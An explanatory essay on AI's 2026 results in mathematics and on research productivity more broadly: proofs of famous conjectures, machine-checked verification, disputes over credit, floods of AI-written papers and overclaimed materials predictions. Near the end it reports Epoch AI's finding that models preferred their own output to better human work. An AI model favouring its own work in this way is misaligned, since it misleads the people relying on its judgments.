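Programs such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof once someone has written it in a formal language, so mathematicians don't have to wait a growing season for a result, as crop researchers do. Extra research effort from AI should therefore produce results sooner in mathematics than in most fields, and in 2026 AI settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics.

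| Month in 2026 | Problem | What AI showed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture: how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | False. More pairs are possible than Paul Erdős supposed in 1946. |
| July | Jacobian conjecture: can a certain kind of polynomial map always be reversed? | False in three or more dimensions |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem: can the equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds? | Yes, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A November proof needed no force. |
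| November | Riemann hypothesis: do the important zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line? | True |
| November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture: does a short path of edges join any two corners of a many-dimensional solid? | False |

People helped with some of these results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude models on the Riemann proof. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI heavily for the November proof about fluids.

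A list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI announced ten other results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success. None of the ten was a Millennium Prize problem, but five weeks later OpenAI had solved one of the seven, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

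### A counterexample that people could explain

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the unit distance result had already inspired further work by August. The company has an interest in saying so, but an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, an independent example, also led to new questions.

A polynomial map in three dimensions turns three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture implied that if such a map never gives the same output for two inputs very close together, it never does so for two inputs far apart either. The AI model Claude Fable found a counterexample, a map that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample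 to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer on the day Alpöge announced it.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much harder to find than to check. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that about 1,300 terms have to cancel for the map to work, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

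Mathematicians soon worked out most of the reason. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can arise this way from three different pairs, depending on which factor is the linear one, so three distant inputs share an output. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from the linear factor, and nearby inputs never share an output. The last step is to restrict this map to a particular three-dimensional slice, which is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for that equivalence.

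In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain why certain terms appear in the map but leave its coefficients as an open problem. The two-dimensional conjecture is also still open. AI closed one question here and gave people a new construction to study, much as believers in the adjacent possible would expect. The example's short length helped, since all of it fits on three lines.

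### Who needed the answer about fluids?

On September 3, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI solution could spoil the problem "as a source of further advances." Much of the problem's value was in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. A yes-or-no answer alone would change little for engineers and weather forecasters, who already know from experience how far they can trust their fluid simulations.

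Those ideas had been developing for years. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had found a way to build a flow in layers. They add a small, rapidly varying ripple to an existing flow. The flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, and then they add another. Tao (2026) describes how Alpöge and Buckmaster extended this method to produce infinite speeds in the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, under a smooth outside force. Their argument contained a lot of AI-written material, which they spent weeks reworking. Buckmaster explained some of the main ideas to Tao by phone.

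OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, which would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The company started on September 1, the day it heard rumors that other people had solved a Millennium problem. Buckmaster believes the rumors were about his work with Alpöge. He had also been putting drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked whether the company had trained its model on them.

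OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had improved its models. Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. OpenAI does not plan to claim the prize.

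The dispute resembles business stealing. On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger proof, which needs no outside force. If they would have found it anyway, OpenAI's $15 million effort produced an answer about ten weeks sooner. That would be a small gain for a problem with no direct application, although the competition may have made the pair work faster.

The harm to mathematics could be much larger. Tao told his followers that even a rumor about someone's progress can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" the problem before the original project reaches its potential. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret. Fewer people could then build on those ideas, and the adjacent possible would grow more slowly even as AI produced more proofs.

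### A proof too long to read

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked the three proofs announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof was readable. The general strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof was clear, but the paper still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof existed only as computer code.

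That code runs to 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 21 years of full-time work to read it.

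Nobody had to read the proof to confirm the result. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that Alpöge's short note on the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

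In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that an answer of this kind is not a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding why it worked. De Toffoli and Duede were writing about Navier–Stokes, before the Riemann proof, and their point is strongest for Navier–Stokes because so little depended on the answer itself.

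The Riemann hypothesis is different because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that it, or the generalized version that Alpöge proved, is true. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 method of testing whether a number is prime was guaranteed to be both correct and fast only on that assumption. All these theorems now hold outright, even if nobody understands the proof. An unreadable proof is worth more when many results already depend on what it proves.

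### Checking has become cheap

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put OpenAI's 166-page paper into a form that Lean could check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook guessed his figure by assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Even if the figure is 100 times too high, the machine was still about 78 times as fast as people would have been.

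AI can also help verify older proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on one since 2024.

Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, and people still need to confirm that its formal statement means what they think it means. Papers written in ordinary language are also hard to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers judging AI-written papers laborious and error-prone, even for experts. Its collection of open problems, *FrontierMath*, includes only problems whose solutions a fairly simple program can verify.

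### Will good problems run out?

Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list were reclassified from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though people had solved some of them years earlier. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems." This is an optimistic version of Karnofsky's mining view, since Bloom treats the easy problems as clutter.

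AI has since begun solving difficult problems as well. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used Claude to prove a conjecture that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The conjecture limits the speedups that quantum computers can offer on certain problems, and some graduate students had built their whole research programs around it. In his November posts, collected under *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Aaronson writes that people would very likely have proved it given some more years.

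A good problem gives these students a way to learn and to make a name, which they lose when AI solves it first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes mixed feelings about seeing OpenAI solve a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. The students' loss resembles the psychic income an artist loses by giving up, except that a student may also lose a first job.

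However, mathematics has not run out of questions. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different. Loosely, this means some formulas are easy to define but take a huge number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Researchers had long considered this a warm-up for the more famous P versus NP problem. Anthropic proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where n is the size of the problem and c is a constant. OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2^n operations. If n is 1,000 and c is 1, Anthropic's bound is only about 500,000 operations, while 2^1,000 has 302 digits, which leaves plenty of room for better theorems.

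The announcements also show that companies concentrate on the same problems. A second proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day has some value if its method is new, but much less than the first proof of something else. Choosing problems well matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. Aaronson describes mathematicians' remaining role as "imposing our will" about which mathematics is interesting.

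### 372 papers at once

OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers on October 6. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. But he has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the clever ideas in all the papers, they could use them to do many new things, some practical.

Understanding even one proof can take weeks. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that good approximate answers to many problems are hard to find. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She spent nearly all her time for several weeks studying the proof with other leading experts and with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then gave a three-hour lecture that still didn't reach the final part of the argument. She found that the proof depends on a new kind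 of code and includes several tricks that may be useful elsewhere.

If each of the 372 papers took one expert a month, the total would be 31 years of work. That isn't much for a profession with many thousands of members, but only a few people know any one of these subjects well enough to do this work, and more results arrive before they have finished. Aaronson writes that he is fatigued and wonders "when if ever we'll have time to digest it all."

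The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson has little sympathy. He imagines G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Indian mathematician Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. The comparison is fair about the value of unrequested results but not about their volume, since Ramanujan didn't send Hardy 372 papers in a day.

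AI can also help people digest results. A team of experts has already written what Aaronson calls a beautiful exposition of the proof of his conjecture, and Tao used a chatbot to check some of his calculations about the Jacobian example. If AI models could build on proofs that nobody has read, human reading time would no longer limit how many new theorems are proved, but it would still limit how much people gained from them.

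Mathematicians have begun to adapt to AI. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose help from AI, according to Quanta Magazine. Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires contributors to state how much of their paper they understand. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss topics including how to evaluate and publish research, according to *Proofs and Prompts* (2026), by the Harvard CMSA summit organizers.

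### More papers on fewer topics

Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so AI can increase the number of papers without making their claims much easier to check. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who began using language models to write then published between 23.7% and 89.3% more, depending on their field and background.

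Polished, complex writing used to be a sign of a good paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with AI, more complex language was associated with weaker work. As a result, editors and reviewers have lost a quick way to decide which papers to read closely, at a time when they have more to read.

Conferences and preprint servers were already under strain in 2025. NeurIPS, an AI conference, received more than 21,000 papers, over twice as many as in 2020, though much of the growth reflects the popularity of the field. The preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review, because it was getting hundreds of review articles a month. Some reviewers have also used AI to write their reviews. Pangram, whose software flagged AI text in books, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for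 ICLR, another large AI conference.

AI may also concentrate research on fewer topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% with AI use, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

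As in Doshi and Hauser's study of short stories, each person seems to gain while the group covers less ground. The career figures may exaggerate the gain, because ambitious scientists with good funding are probably more likely to take up AI. A plausible cause of the narrowing is that AI works best where there is already a lot of data, which draws people to established subjects. But most of the period Hao and colleagues studied came before chatbots, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who wrote with language models cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and less-known papers. Newer tools may therefore lead scientists to read more widely, even if older ones narrowed the range of subjects they studied.

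### Two million crystals

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its AI program for materials science, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. DeepMind judged about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of those, or about one in 500.

The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the predictions were minor variations on known materials. You also can't tell from a list of stable crystals which ones would make a better battery.

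In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, which suggested that such predictions could be tested quickly. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laboratory's measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

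Later programs are meant to target a useful property from the start instead of listing every stable material. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, designed a crystal to have a chosen stiffness, and a laboratory made it and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the material was the same as one reported in 1972 and included in the program's training data, so the check for novelty had apparently failed.

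Materials science therefore has something like Riehl and Rubin's catalog of melodies. Candidates are easy to produce, but good ones are still hard to find. The limit is tighter than in mathematics because each candidate needs laboratory work, and testing whether it is useful takes even longer.

### Faster tasks, steady progress

AI companies have good reasons to use AI in their own research, and plenty of computing power for it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers.

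Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, was saying that AI's help in building new AI was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

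These reports conflict less than they seem to, because finishing more tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, 300 hours in all. Agents try every task and succeed at 46. If someone spends half an hour checking each attempt and then does the other 54 tasks by hand, the total is 50 + 162 = 212 hours, so the team works about 1.4 times as fast. If each check takes an hour and 23 minutes, the team saves no time. Even with instant checking, it would work only 1.85 times as fast. Tasks that need large experiments would still have to wait for computers to run them.

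Epoch AI found that people can't yet leave this checking to the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

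The same companies' models can solve problems that defeated mathematicians for more than a century. Each of those problems posed a precise question that people already considered important, and a program could confirm the answer. Most research tasks have neither advantage, so a model has to decide what is worth pursuing and recognize when its result isn't good enough. At present, research is limited mainly by a shortage of this judgment, and of people's time to supply it, rather than by a shortage of possible discoveries. The mathematics of 2026 is good evidence of that for problems people had already posed, but weaker evidence for corn or cancer drugs, where nobody has yet managed to increase the number of reliable tests as easily as the number of ideas.
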